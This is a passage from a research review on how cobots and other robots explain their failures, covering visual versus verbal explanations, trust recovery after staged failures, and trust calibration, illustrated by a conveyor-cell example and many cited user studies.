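- For the caddy, speech alone helped people identify the section quickly.
- For the grasp, more people found the answer quickly with projection or speech, but more people also reported that they could not find it at all. Physical replay took longer but led to accurate answers.

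The effect on trust is unclear. Han and colleagues call the trust and workload findings inconclusive, but the abstract of the later full study reports that both favoured the combination.

A replay of recorded commands can also drift. After a navigation replay, the robot stopped a few centimetres from its original position. Han and colleagues warn that its gripper might hover over the wrong section of the caddy, so a worker asking where the part went would get a wrong answer. Replay also poses a risk to people, because the arm moves again in a cell where someone may now be standing. Using only projection avoids this risk and takes less time.

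A physical replay would not explain the missed part at 14:32, since it would only show the arm staying still. Projecting what the robot has detected would help more. Han and colleagues' system projects white light onto the parts the robot has recognised. If the conveyor cell did the same, the part the light barrier missed would travel along the belt unlit, and the worker could see the problem as it happened.

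### Projected and augmented-reality displays beside a cobot

*Projection Mapping Implementation* (2020) argues that information projected onto the workspace is visible from farther away than the same information on a monitor. It also argues that projection saves people from having to match positions on a screen to positions on the table, a step that can lead to mistakes. The paper describes software that lets researchers test these advantages.

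Newer displays for people working beside robots mostly show what a robot can do, which also helps people judge explanations of what it did. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) compared four AR markers showing the limits of a robot's field of view, which was narrower than people might assume. Two markers were at the robot's eyes and head, and two extended to or stood on the table. In the study, 41 people worked with the robot on an assembly task. Making the eye sockets look deeper improved people's accuracy about what the robot could see, and a manufacturer could build deeper sockets into the robot's head without AR equipment.

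*ReachVox* (2025) shows in virtual reality which places a robot arm can reach. Six participants said it made the task easier and faster, and six found they could solve the task without moving the robot. Two found the display confusing at first, and one had to move the robot out of the way to see it. A display like this could expose a false explanation. For example, if the screen beside the conveyor showed "out of reach" as the reason for a missed part when the part was well inside the marked zone, the worker could see that the reason was wrong.

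Timing affects whether people connect a visual signal with the robot's action. In *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 216 participants an on-screen robot that tilted its camera head towards a target and reached for it with an arm. The arm started moving between 400 milliseconds before the head and two seconds after it. The researchers used reaction times to measure whether participants spontaneously took the robot's point of view, but did not ask them whether they saw a causal link. They conclude that a signal of what the robot has perceived should come no more than 600 milliseconds before the action, and never after it. After a second experiment, they also recommend that the action match the perception more than 90% of the time.

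Cobot designers could use these figures as a starting point for timing a projected highlight, although nobody in the experiments worked beside a physical robot. The figures describe only what looks like a cause to people. If a projector lit up a part 300 milliseconds before every arm movement, people would probably think the part was the reason for the movement, even if the controller had ignored it.

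### The medicine-bottle experiment

The best-known comparison of visual and written robot explanations, *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019), used a robot that opens medicine bottles. The researchers chose this task because safety caps require a push or a pinch that an observer can't see. They recorded 64 human demonstrations on three bottles with a glove that measured hand positions and forces. One bottle had no safety lock, one needed a push and a twist, and one needed a pinch and a twist.

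The robot learned two models from these recordings. A symbolic planner learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A haptic (touch-based) model learned to predict the next action from the forces on the gripper. Since a gripper and a human hand produce different force patterns, this model first translated the robot's readings into their human equivalents. A third program combined the two by choosing the action that best fitted both the learned sequences and the current forces. Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* reports that the robot performed best with this combination.

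Each model also supplied a display. The symbolic display showed the planned steps as the robot worked through them, and the haptic display showed the forces that determined the next action. The text version summarised the key actions, for example that the robot had pushed the cap three times and twisted it three times. According to Cosmos' *How can we trust AI if we don't know what it's thinking*, five groups of participants received, respectively, no explanation, the symbolic display, the haptic display, both displays and the text.

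The researchers measured trust in two ways. After watching the robot with an explanation, participants rated their trust in its ability to open a medicine bottle from 0 to 100. They then watched new attempts without an explanation and predicted the robot's next actions. The researchers treated good predictions as a sign of justified trust, since someone who understands the robot should be able to predict what it will do.

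Edmonds and colleagues found that comprehensive, real-time displays of the robot's internal decisions promoted trust more than the text summaries did. They also found that the best explanations for trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to performance. Showing factory staff the signal that contributes most to a cobot's success may therefore not be the best way to reassure them. More worryingly, a display that people find reassuring may leave out the signal that the robot depends on.

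The experiment is weaker evidence for pictures over words than it first appears, because the displays ran alongside the action and covered each step, while the text summarized the whole attempt in a sentence or two. The text also described what the robot did but not why. A running commentary such as "pushing again because the cap has not released" would have made a fairer comparison. The symbolic display also consisted largely of words, since it mostly showed the names of actions. For industrial work, the clearest lesson is the value of showing force, because a cobot pressing a bearing into a housing looks the same whether the fit is good or the bearing is jammed, but a force curve shows the difference.

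### Questions that need words

A picture shows a particular scene, so it can answer questions about particular things, such as which object the robot picked up, where an obstacle was or when the robot committed to a plan. It can't easily express "not", "if" or "or". The worker who asks why the robot didn't photograph the part has already seen the idle arm, so another picture of it adds nothing. The worker needs to know that the loading signal was off. A red cross projected onto the light barrier could convey this, but only to somebody who already knew what the cross meant.

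Conditions are even harder to draw. The rule "I inspect when the feed is on and the part is reachable" fits on one line of text. Showing the same rule in pictures would require a scene for each combination of feed and position, and viewers would have to work out which differences between the scenes mattered. The critical states have this weakness, since people have to infer a general rule from ten examples.

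Words can also answer some "where" questions. Han and Yanco's participants could quickly identify the caddy section from speech alone, presumably because a section has a short name, such as "top right". An obstacle that blocked part of the floor has no such name, so projecting its outline is easier than describing it. A cobot cell could often use words and projections together. For the missed part, a spot of light on the barrier would show the worker which sensor to check, and the line "Part not inspected: loading signal off" would give the reason.

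## Do explanations restore trust after a robot fails at shared work?

A worker who reads "Part not inspected: loading signal off" knows where to look for the fault, but may still not rely on the cobot again. To study whether explanations restore trust, researchers usually make a robot fail on purpose, vary what people hear or read about the failure, and ask how much they trust the robot. The results depend partly on exactly what the researchers ask.

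### What a trust rating measures

*Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures* (Glawe, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) describes trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. The quickest way to measure it is to have people answer "How much do you trust the robot?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Short questionnaires such as the Muir Trust Scale cover predictability, reliability, competence and overall trust, and researchers average the answers into one score.

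Multi-dimensional questionnaires score each aspect of trust separately. The one in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) covers four aspects: performance, utility, purpose (the intentions people see behind the robot) and transparency (whether they feel they understand how it works).

In Roesler's experiment, 51 people worked with a Panda, an industrial robot arm, to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked discs. The arm pointed to the peg to take a disc from and the peg to put it on. The participants moved the discs, checked each step against a printed solution, and pressed an emergency button if the robot went wrong. Some had read that the robot was a colleague called Paul, others that it was a tool called PR-5. After a block without faults, the robot gave a wrong instruction, which for some participants also broke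 the puzzle's rule against putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

General trust fell from 84.75 to 64.31 out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups. The questionnaire did show two differences. People who had seen the robot break the rule scored its purpose lower (3.05 out of 4, against 3.38), and people who had worked with "Paul" scored the robot's transparency higher (3.02 against 2.59). Both robots behaved identically and explained nothing, so a name and a short character sketch alone apparently made the robot seem easier to understand.

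These differences are tentative because Roesler recruited fewer people than planned and her checks failed. Participants did not see Paul as more human-like than PR-5, or find one type of failure easier to understand than the other. Still, an explanation could plausibly also make a robot seem more transparent without changing how well people think it performs.

Some scales also include questions about whether a robot is sincere or ethical. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad Model*, report that people sometimes answer these questions with "does not apply", especially if the robot does not look human or speak. These people explain that the robot has no will of its own or only serves somebody else. A worker who rates the sincerity of a cobot arm may instead be rating the company that installed it.

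Another way to measure trust is to make people risk something. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, gave 326 online participants $10 and showed them videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers:

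perceived reliability = choice × confidence

The score multiplies the choice, +1 for the robot or −1 for the coin, by the confidence rating. Someone who bets on the robot with a confidence of 4, sees it fail, and then bets on the coin with a confidence of 3 drops from +4 to −3. Real money depends on the choice but not on the confidence rating. The score also measures only whether people expect the robot to succeed, and a worker may expect a cobot to succeed without feeling safe next to it.

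Body signals are harder to interpret. In *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) recorded the heart-rate variability of 80 industrial engineering students working with a cobot. Signs of arousal rose after the robot made errors, but they also rose when a projector displayed helpful instructions on the workspace. The instructions improved performance and ratings, and the researchers interpret the accompanying rise in arousal as engagement. A factory that monitored only heart rates could not distinguish this response from the response to errors.

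### A partial recovery in a virtual warehouse

Glawe and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether information restores trust in a cobot. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets worked with a cobot in a simulated warehouse. When they pulled a lever, the cobot took a package from the shelf and handed it to them, and they put it on a table.

Each participant did six tasks in random order. Two went smoothly. In the other four, either the gripper did not work or the cobot crashed into a second shelf and knocked it over. After half of the failures, a screen beside the cobot showed information about the failure and the next steps. Participants then climbed a staircase to fetch the package themselves and rated their trust from 1 to 6.

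| Average trust after a failure | No information | Information on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper does not work | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Cobot knocks over a shelf | 2.35 | 2.76 |

Trust averaged 4.04 after the tasks without a failure and 2.71 across all four failures. The average drop was about one and a half times the standard deviation of the individual drops (d = 1.53).

The information had a partial eta squared of 0.143, meaning it explained about 14% of the variation in trust that the other effects did not. Glawe and colleagues follow convention in calling this a large effect, but it looks smaller in points on the trust scale. An unexplained failure lowered trust by 1.47 points on average, and the information restored about 0.28 of them, or roughly a fifth.

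The participants also rated their autonomy, the sense of acting by their own choice. The information reversed about a quarter of the drop caused by the failures, although it gave participants no alternative to taking the stairs. Glawe and colleagues suggest that being told a reason for the failure and the next steps made the situation feel less imposed.

The screen displayed the failure and the next steps together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also compared this information only with no information, so a bare "Error" message might have had some of the same effect. The researchers did not check whether participants read the screen, and if some did not, the benefit for those who did could be larger than the averages suggest.

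### Naming the cause or only the failed step

LeMasurier and colleagues did include a bare error message. Their 186 online participants watched videos of a Fetch robot helping to fill gearbox kits in a mock factory. An experimenter caused three failures: the screw bin was empty, somebody moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or the caddy was too far away. Participants saw each failure once, with a different message each time.

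The bare message was "I could not complete my task." A "reactive" message added the step that had failed, for example that the robot could not pick the screw because it could not detect one. In a "proactive" message, the robot gave the cause before attempting the step. To make this possible, programmers had added checks to the robot's behaviour tree for conditions such as whether the caddy was within reach.

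| | Bare error message | Failed step named | Cause named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: caddy too far away | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |

Trust was 0.81 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) higher with the cause than with the bare message. The gain in understanding was more striking, particularly for the caddy.

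Naming only the failed step sometimes misled people. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard this message concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% of those who heard the bare message. The wording suggests this conclusion, since "not able to detect" sounds like a fault in the camera. Across all three failures, people were also more confident in their diagnosis after this message than after the bare one. The message resembles the answers that Han and colleagues' method generates from a behaviour tree, so the conveyor cobot's "I could not process part because part loaded? failed" could similarly lead a worker to look for a missing part instead of a dirty sensor.

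The comparison between the bare message and the message naming the failed step is the least confounded, because the robot gave both after the failure. It explained the cause earlier, so timing may explain part of that explanation's advantage. People who heard the cause also did not have to watch the robot attempt something that could not work.

Ratings of timing can be unreliable. Participants rated the robot's timing as more appropriate when it named the failed step than when it gave the bare message (4.35 against 3.76 out of 7), although it spoke at the same point in both conditions. One participant complained that the robot had stood still for a long time and then given no explanation. People may expect a short message to come quickly, or their general opinion of a message may affect every rating they give it.

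None of these experiments compared explaining the cause of a failure with apologizing for it. An apology might raise trust as much, but it wouldn't tell a worker that a screw bin was empty. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare an apology with an explanation of the same length, given at the same point in the task.

Giving a reason may also do less for trust when a failure has serious consequences. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which justifying a failure reduced the loss of trust only if the consequences were minor. Glawe and colleagues' averages point the other way, with a larger gain after the cobot knocked over the shelf (0.41 points) than after the gripper failure (0.14). However, the difference was not statistically significant, and participants could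 finish the task after either failure. Neither result shows how people would react to an explanation after a robot had hurt somebody.

### When the robot fails again and again

A factory worker may see the same fault many times in a shift. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the experiment whose design the other paper describes. In the experiment, 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot helped a two-armed Baxter robot put 16 objects on a shelf over four rounds. The robot failed with nine of the objects because they did not fit in its gripper, were too heavy to carry, or belonged on a lower shelf that its arm could not reach.

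After each failure, the robot shook its head and spoke. At the lowest level of detail, it named the failed action and asked for help: "I can't place the object. Place it for me." The medium level added the cause. The highest level also mentioned the last step that had worked and explained in detail what the person should do. Three groups heard the same level throughout. Two other groups started with the highest level and heard less detail in later rounds.

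People had the most trouble with the lower shelf. In the first round, only two of the 11 people who heard the short message put the object in the right place, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the most detailed one. Many apparently understood that the robot needed help but put the object on the upper shelf. People who kept hearing the short message did no better with practice. Two of 11 succeeded in each of the third and fourth rounds, compared with eight of 11 with the most detailed message.

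The group that heard the full explanation once and short messages afterwards succeeded more often than the group that heard only short messages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 11 people who heard the full explanation first, four succeeded in one of the last two rounds and seven in the other. This fits the idea that a robot can explain a fault fully the first time and more briefly after that.

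In a third group, the robot gave a little less detail each round and was silent in the fourth. Khanna and colleagues write that this group did worse once the robot stopped speaking, but their results table has the numbers for the last two rounds reversed. They also conclude that the groups with shrinking explanations performed about as well as the group with full ones. With 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

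These results measure how well people helped the robot and how satisfied they were with its explanations, but not whether their trust lasted. In Glawe and colleagues' experiment, each participant experienced four failures and rated their trust after each one, but the published averages do not separate the first failure from the fourth. It is therefore still unknown whether an explanation restores less trust the third time someone hears it.

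The robot's performance between failures may matter more than anything it says. Violette and colleagues' robot never apologised or explained its failures. People lowered its reliability score by an average of 3.40 points after seeing it fail to grasp the bottle, and by 2.46 after seeing it freeze for 15 seconds. All participants then watched two successful attempts, and 95% then bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The average score remained slightly lower among people whose first video had ended in failure (3.88) than among those whose first video had ended in success (4.58).

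The freeze is the closest match to the idle arm at the conveyor. A cobot that fails once and then inspects 200 parts correctly would probably regain most of a worker's trust without explaining anything. But while there is dust on the light barrier, the cobot will keep missing parts. An explanation may therefore help trust most by helping somebody fix the fault, so that the robot can start succeeding again. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) is consistent with this view. It reports that explanations improved both trust and task performance in an experiment on motion-planning errors, but it does not show that one led to the other.

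Some failures do not lower trust in a robot because people do not notice them. In a study by Violette and colleagues, a robot threw away a reusable thermos flask and left the bottle on the table. 42% of viewers counted this as a success, and the average reliability score hardly changed. An honest explanation of that mistake would probably, and rightly, lower trust.

### How much detail people can use

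In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, people did best with the longest message, but its instruction may have been the useful part. For the lower shelf, the medium message explained that the destination was out of the arm's reach and then just asked the person to place the object. The longest message specified that the object should go on the part of the shelf the robot could not reach. Only four or five of the 11 people who heard the medium message succeeded in the later rounds, compared with eight who heard the longest. So explaining the cause of a failure may not be enough if people still have to work out what to do next.

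More detail made no difference when people could see the solution. If an object did not fit in the gripper, everyone who heard the shortest or longest message handed it over. For heavy objects, the medium message had the worst results in the first round, with six successes out of 11, compared with nine for the shortest message and 32 out of 33 for the longest. The researchers suggest that extra information can hinder people if it does not point to a solution. But the short and medium groups differed by only three people, and the difference had disappeared by the later rounds.

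Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of detail in the first round, even though the success rate for the lower shelf was more than three times as high with the longest message as with the shortest. A factory that chose its messages by asking staff which they liked could easily keep one that does not work.

None of the experiments tested whether detailed explanations tire people over a shift. Khanna and colleagues' longest message about the lower shelf has 34 words and takes about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary speaking pace. The short one has nine words and takes about four seconds. Nine messages in a session are tolerable, but the conveyor operator can't spare 14 seconds for one.

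Biton and colleagues' results suggest that extra information can slow people down in simple tasks. When students and the cobot took turns building a tower of blocks, they were fastest with no cues. In a harder task, where they pulled strings together to guide a ball along a path, they were fastest with instructions projected onto the workspace.

The researchers also made the cobot stop, give contradictory status information or move in an unexpected but safe way. Stops mainly reduced how reliable people thought the robot was, while unexpected movements mainly reduced how safe they felt. Biton and colleagues report that combined spoken and visual feedback helped trust recover, but they give no effect sizes and call the results on errors preliminary. The feedback was also mostly directions such as "Pull left". They sensibly advise explaining the reasons for a failure, but they did not compare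 feedback that named a cause with feedback that didn't.

The best message for the conveyor would probably state the cause briefly and then give a next step, for example, "Loading signal off. Check the light barrier."

### From volunteers to factory staff

Most participants in these experiments were students, other volunteers or people recruited online, and only three of Glawe and colleagues' 39 participants worked in production. The sessions were also short. Roesler's lasted about 35 minutes, and LeMasurier and colleagues' typically took 25. The researchers staged the failures and prepared matching explanations, so participants almost always heard a true explanation, whereas the software in a real robot cell may give the wrong cause.

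Video studies have some value for this purpose. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) tested four ways of explaining four types of failure with 24 people in the same room as the robot, and their results were consistent with an earlier online study. But the people in the room still had no production target to meet and no job at risk.

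Cameron and colleagues planned the same experiment for three groups, and their experience shows what changes when researchers move into a factory. Participants were to guide a KUKA iiwa, a cobot arm, over narrow tubes and use it to extract bolts. The experiment tested graphical signs, so it provides no evidence about explanations after failures.

University staff and students saw little risk in taking part. Workers at a non-unionised manufacturing firm feared that performing poorly could count against them in redundancies. The researchers held focus groups and design workshops with the staff, promised to give the firm only combined results, and were then able to run the experiment. The experiment never started at a unionised aerospace firm that was already in dispute with its workforce over automation. The workers did not believe the researchers were independent, and the managers worried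 the answers would reflect attitudes to the firm.

Cameron and colleagues argue that trust in a robot depends partly on trust in whoever deploys it. An explanation like "Part placed out of reach" gives the cause of a failure, but it also records a worker's mistake, and the robot cell may store it with the time and shift. Workers who expect managers to use these records against them may trust the robot less the more precisely it explains its failures. Before installing such a system, a factory should agree with its staff on who can read the messages and for what purpose.

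The direction of some results should carry over to a production line better than their size. Factory workers are probably no worse than online volunteers at using a clearly stated cause, and may well be better because they know the equipment. They may also need it less, since an experienced operator could recognise a dirty light barrier without any message. The amount of trust a message restores will probably vary much more, depending on the workers' experience with the cobot, its usual reliability and the consequences of a failure. *A matter of consequences*, a study of robot errors, found that errors damaged trust more if they were severe or came early in the interaction, so good explanations may be especially valuable in a cobot's first weeks.

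A factory could test this itself by alternating, over several weeks, between a bare error message and one that gives a cause and a next step. It could measure how long people take to clear a fault, how often they call maintenance, and how often they take over work the cobot could have done. It could also give them a questionnaire that scores performance, transparency and safety separately, and repeat it after a month to see whether any benefit lasts.

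Higher trust is not always the right goal for such a trial. In *How to Achieve Human-Centered Automation* (Legler, Langer and colleagues, 2025), 48 people did a manufacturing task with a heavy-load robot in a realistic test environment. In the control group, trust stayed high throughout, and people tended to disregard the robot's failures. A feedback system lowered trust and reduced safety-critical behaviour, which was more common among people who trusted the robot more. Some loss of trust after a failure may therefore be appropriate caution for someone working beside a heavy robot.

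## Do explanations help people predict the robot and know when not to rely on it?

An explanation that raises trust can do harm, because too much trust may make people careless beside a robot. A better goal is trust calibration, the match between how much a person relies on a robot and how reliable it is in a given situation.

Reliance is a behavior, such as accepting a robot's verdict without checking it, while trust is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes the two and notes that their relationship is not linear. Relying on a machine too much is called over-reliance or misuse, and relying too little is called under-reliance or disuse.

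### Two workers and one robot

Suppose the conveyor robot judges 200 parts. It is right about 90 of 100 ordinary parts, but only 40 of 100 unusual ones, such as parts on blue trays. One worker accepts every verdict. Another accepts the verdicts on ordinary parts and checks the unusual parts by hand, which always gives the right answer. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Always accepts | Checks only unusual parts |
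|---|---|---|
| Parts checked by hand | 0 | 100 |
| Mistakes accepted, ordinary parts | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes accepted, unusual parts | 60 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 130 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Robot's right verdicts accepted unchecked | 100% | 69% |
| Robot's wrong verdicts accepted unchecked | 100% | 14% |

The worker who always accepts would probably give the robot a higher trust rating. If a reassuring explanation persuaded the other worker to stop checking, the average trust rating would rise, but that worker would accept 70 mistakes instead of 10.

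An explanation improves calibration only if it helps people distinguish cases where the robot is likely to be right from cases where it is likely to be wrong. Making people more cautious in general is not enough. A third worker who checked a random half of the parts would do as many checks as the second but would still accept 35 mistakes. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of AI decision aids, measures calibration by comparing how often people follow correct and incorrect suggestions, a comparison similar to the last two rows of the table.

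How much reliance is appropriate also depends on what a mistake costs. If the robot is right with probability p, an accepted mistake costs L and a check costs c, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a check takes one minute and an accepted mistake causes five minutes of rework. Accepting a verdict without checking it then leads, on average, to half a minute of rework for an ordinary part and three minutes for an unusual one, so only the unusual parts are worth checking. If a mistake took 20 minutes to fix, the worker should check both kinds.

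### Diagnosing a fault

To check the right parts, a worker needs some idea of when and why the robot fails. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which explanations give non-experts that idea. Its 70 online participants saw a simulated Fetch robot fail to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Everyone diagnosed six failures without help, then 12 more with the type of explanation assigned to their group.

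One group received no explanation. The other four all learned which action had failed. One of these groups learned nothing more, one also learned the cause in the robot's surroundings, one also learned the last step the robot had completed, and one learned all three. When an object was hidden, the group given the shortest explanation learned only that the robot could not find the object. The group given the longest also learned that the robot had finished scanning and that the object was hidden from view.

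People told the cause improved more at identifying the failure than people told only about actions. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people given no explanation. Das and colleagues recommend including the last completed step too, but the evidence for this is weaker because they report a significant difference only between people told about that step and people given no explanation.

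The fullest explanation also helped with internal faults, such as a software error, that nobody could see in the pictures.

The researchers then trained a neural network on the kitchen failures and had it explain failures in an office. Across ten trained versions, its output was right about 82% of the time. Of 41 new participants, those shown explanations from the best version did about as well as those given hand-written ones. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small disadvantage. The network sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, and these problems need different remedies. Participants also saw their score after each answer, feedback that factory workers rarely get.

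### Predicting what the robot will do next

Prediction requires people to apply what they have learned to a new case. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Amount*, questioned whether more information always helps them do this. In their study, 36 people watched a robot do classification tasks that followed easy, moderate or hard rules. They did so with full explanations, with under-specified ones that left some of the reasoning to them, and with no explanation. They understood the robot's actions best with the under-specified explanations.

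Zhang and colleagues attribute this to self-explanation, an effect known from education research in which people learn more when they work out part of an answer themselves. At the conveyor, a worker told "Rejected because of the left edge" would still have to find the chip.

This seems to conflict with Khanna and colleagues' shelf experiment, in which people often failed when the message left them to work out where to put an object. But Khanna's participants had to act at once, while Zhang's were observing a robot and could think about its rules. Incomplete explanations may therefore suit a training session better than a stoppage.

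Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested self-explanation more directly. In this thesis, 39 online participants learned how two simulated robots choose their routes across a grid. One robot delivered packages and lost points for crossing mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to make each move cheaper. (The screen showed coloured shapes instead of mud, so that people could not rely on what they already knew.)

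All participants watched the same demonstrations and practised on the same new grids. One group only predicted the robot's route. Another also had to explain its predictions in writing. A third saw a wrong route, taken from the common mistakes of earlier participants, and had to explain and correct the error.

The abstract says these exercises improved retention, but the results do not establish this. None of the six hypotheses was supported, and the groups did not differ significantly immediately after training or a day or so later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the control group got worse. However, only eight of the 13 people who had explained their own predictions came back for the second test, compared with 12 of 14 in the control group, and those who returned may have been more motivated.

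Narayan also found that people who reasoned about the robot's costs and rewards generally predicted its routes better than people who copied the demonstrations or restated the task. Those who reasoned this way may just have been better at puzzles, but a trainer could still usefully ask new staff what trade-offs the robot is making.

There is less evidence from assembly work. In *Exploratory user study on verbalization of explanations* (Kumar, Parmet and Edan, 2024), people assembled gears with a robot that gave one of three levels of explanation. The levels varied in verbosity (how precise and detailed an explanation is) and justification (whether it gives a reason for the robot's action), as defined in a later paper, *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025). Trust was the only measure that differed significantly, and only between the medium and low levels. There was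 a trend towards better understanding, but a factory that used only a trust questionnaire would have found an effect without knowing whether anyone understood the robot better.

Timing may matter as much as detail. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi recruited 85 people for a video study of a robot that folded and moved clothes, sometimes with errors. Short explanations in real time scored highest on a measure of how readable and predictable the robot was, followed by detailed explanations given when the robot changed its plan.

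In *Robot Reasoning Architecture for Transparent Collaborative Disassembly*, Pietras, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) tested a system for a robot designed for industrial work. The system explains errors and shows which actions the robot can currently take, based on the conditions each action requires. In a study with 30 people, visual transparency reduced programming time and errors. The list of available actions may have contributed as much as the error explanations, since it lets people avoid mistakes.

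### A scout robot with a faulty camera

None of these studies measured whether people ignored a robot when it was wrong. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) came much closer, though its robot existed only in an online simulation. The robot scouted buildings in a town and told a human teammate whether each was safe. The teammate then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again.

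The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for robots that can't observe the state directly and have to calculate how likely each possible state is. Software inserted these probabilities and the sensor readings into sentence templates.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reveal a mistake. Suppose 30% of buildings contain gunmen, and the camera misses them 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the camera reports nothing, the probability that the building is safe is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 89%. The microphone then picks up a suspicious conversation, which happens in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of those without. The probability that the building is safe falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.072), or about 66%. The robot might still call the building safe, but the lower probability gives its team-mate a reason to put on the gear.

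Wang and colleagues compared a robot that was always right with one whose faulty camera sometimes made it call a dangerous building safe. The robot gave only its verdict, or added readings from two sensors (chemical detector and camera), readings from three (with the microphone), or its confidence as a percentage. They analysed data from 202 people, each of whom worked with one version for three missions. These are the averages for the faulty robot:

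| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

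The two-sensor explanation did not improve decisions. Someone who realised the camera was faulty still could not tell whether a particular building was safe. The microphone gave people a second way to judge the danger, and the confidence figure showed them when the robot's evidence conflicted.

Trust in the faulty robot rose almost to the level of trust in the perfect one (6.46), although its camera was no better. People's decisions show that they were using the robot better, though the trust ratings alone would suggest over-reliance. They may have been rating the robot's verdicts and warnings together.

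The table also allows a rough estimate of how their reliance changed. Each decision was either to wear the gear or not, so a correct decision meant following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Suppose the robot was right equally often in the verdict-only and confidence groups. Between these groups, the share of decisions that followed the robot rose by 10.4 percentage points and the share of correct decisions by 20.0:

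change in following right advice = (10.4 + 20.0) / 2 = 15.2 points

change in following wrong advice = (10.4 − 20.0) / 2 = −4.8 points

By this estimate, most of the improvement came from people following the robot more when it was right, and a smaller part from people following it less when it was wrong. The estimate is approximate because teams that failed a mission had to search the town again, which could have changed how often the robot was right.

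An explanation can help people know when to doubt a robot without telling them what is wrong with it. The confidence group felt they understood the robot's decision-making, but the explanations they received did not identify the camera as the faulty part. Wang and colleagues point out that these explanations would not help anyone repair the robot.

Explanations made no significant difference with the perfect robot. The effects with the faulty one may be somewhat exaggerated, since all 18 people excluded for incomplete data were in groups that received explanations. If those people found the extra text confusing or tiresome, the results from the remaining participants would overstate its usefulness.

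### When a cobot says "I can" or "I cannot"

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) examined the question in a setting closer to factory work. Thirty-two people wearing mixed-reality headsets worked with a virtual Panda cobot to take apart electric-car batteries. They placed each battery within reach and told the robot which screw to loosen. In some runs the robot loosened every screw, while in others it failed with the rusty ones and, on the last battery, hit the casing and caused a virtual explosion.

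Everyone first worked with both the reliable and the unreliable robot, neither of which commented on its abilities. Half then continued with the reliable robot and half with the unreliable one. Before each rusty screw, the robot announced "I can" or "I cannot". These announcements were always correct in one run and always incorrect in the other. They told people about the limits of the robot's ability, but they were not post-hoc explanations because they came before the action and gave no reason.

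| Average trust (1 to 7) | No announcement | Correct announcement | Incorrect announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable robot | 5.81 | 5.62 | 4.50 |
| Unreliable robot | 3.25 | 4.88 | 4.19 |

Correct announcements significantly raised trust in the unreliable robot but did not significantly change trust in the reliable one. Incorrect announcements significantly lowered trust in the reliable robot. With the unreliable robot, a false "I can" did not significantly change trust, although average trust was higher than with no announcement. The runs without announcements always came first, so part of this increase may be due to growing familiarity with the robot and its failures.

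The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants could not act on what they heard. When the robot announced "I cannot", they still had to approve the attempt. A worker at a real disassembly station would loosen that screw by hand, so the announcement would be useful even if it did not change the trust rating. Alhaji and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a remotely controlled robot, in which feedback about the robot's confidence improved how people divided control between themselves and the robot but did not change their trust.

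Alhaji and colleagues suggest that deliberately incorrect feedback could lower trust when it is too high. This would probably make calibration worse, because a false "I cannot" leads people to take over a task that the robot would have done correctly and gives them a reason to ignore the next true warning.

### Convincing explanations from a robot that is wrong

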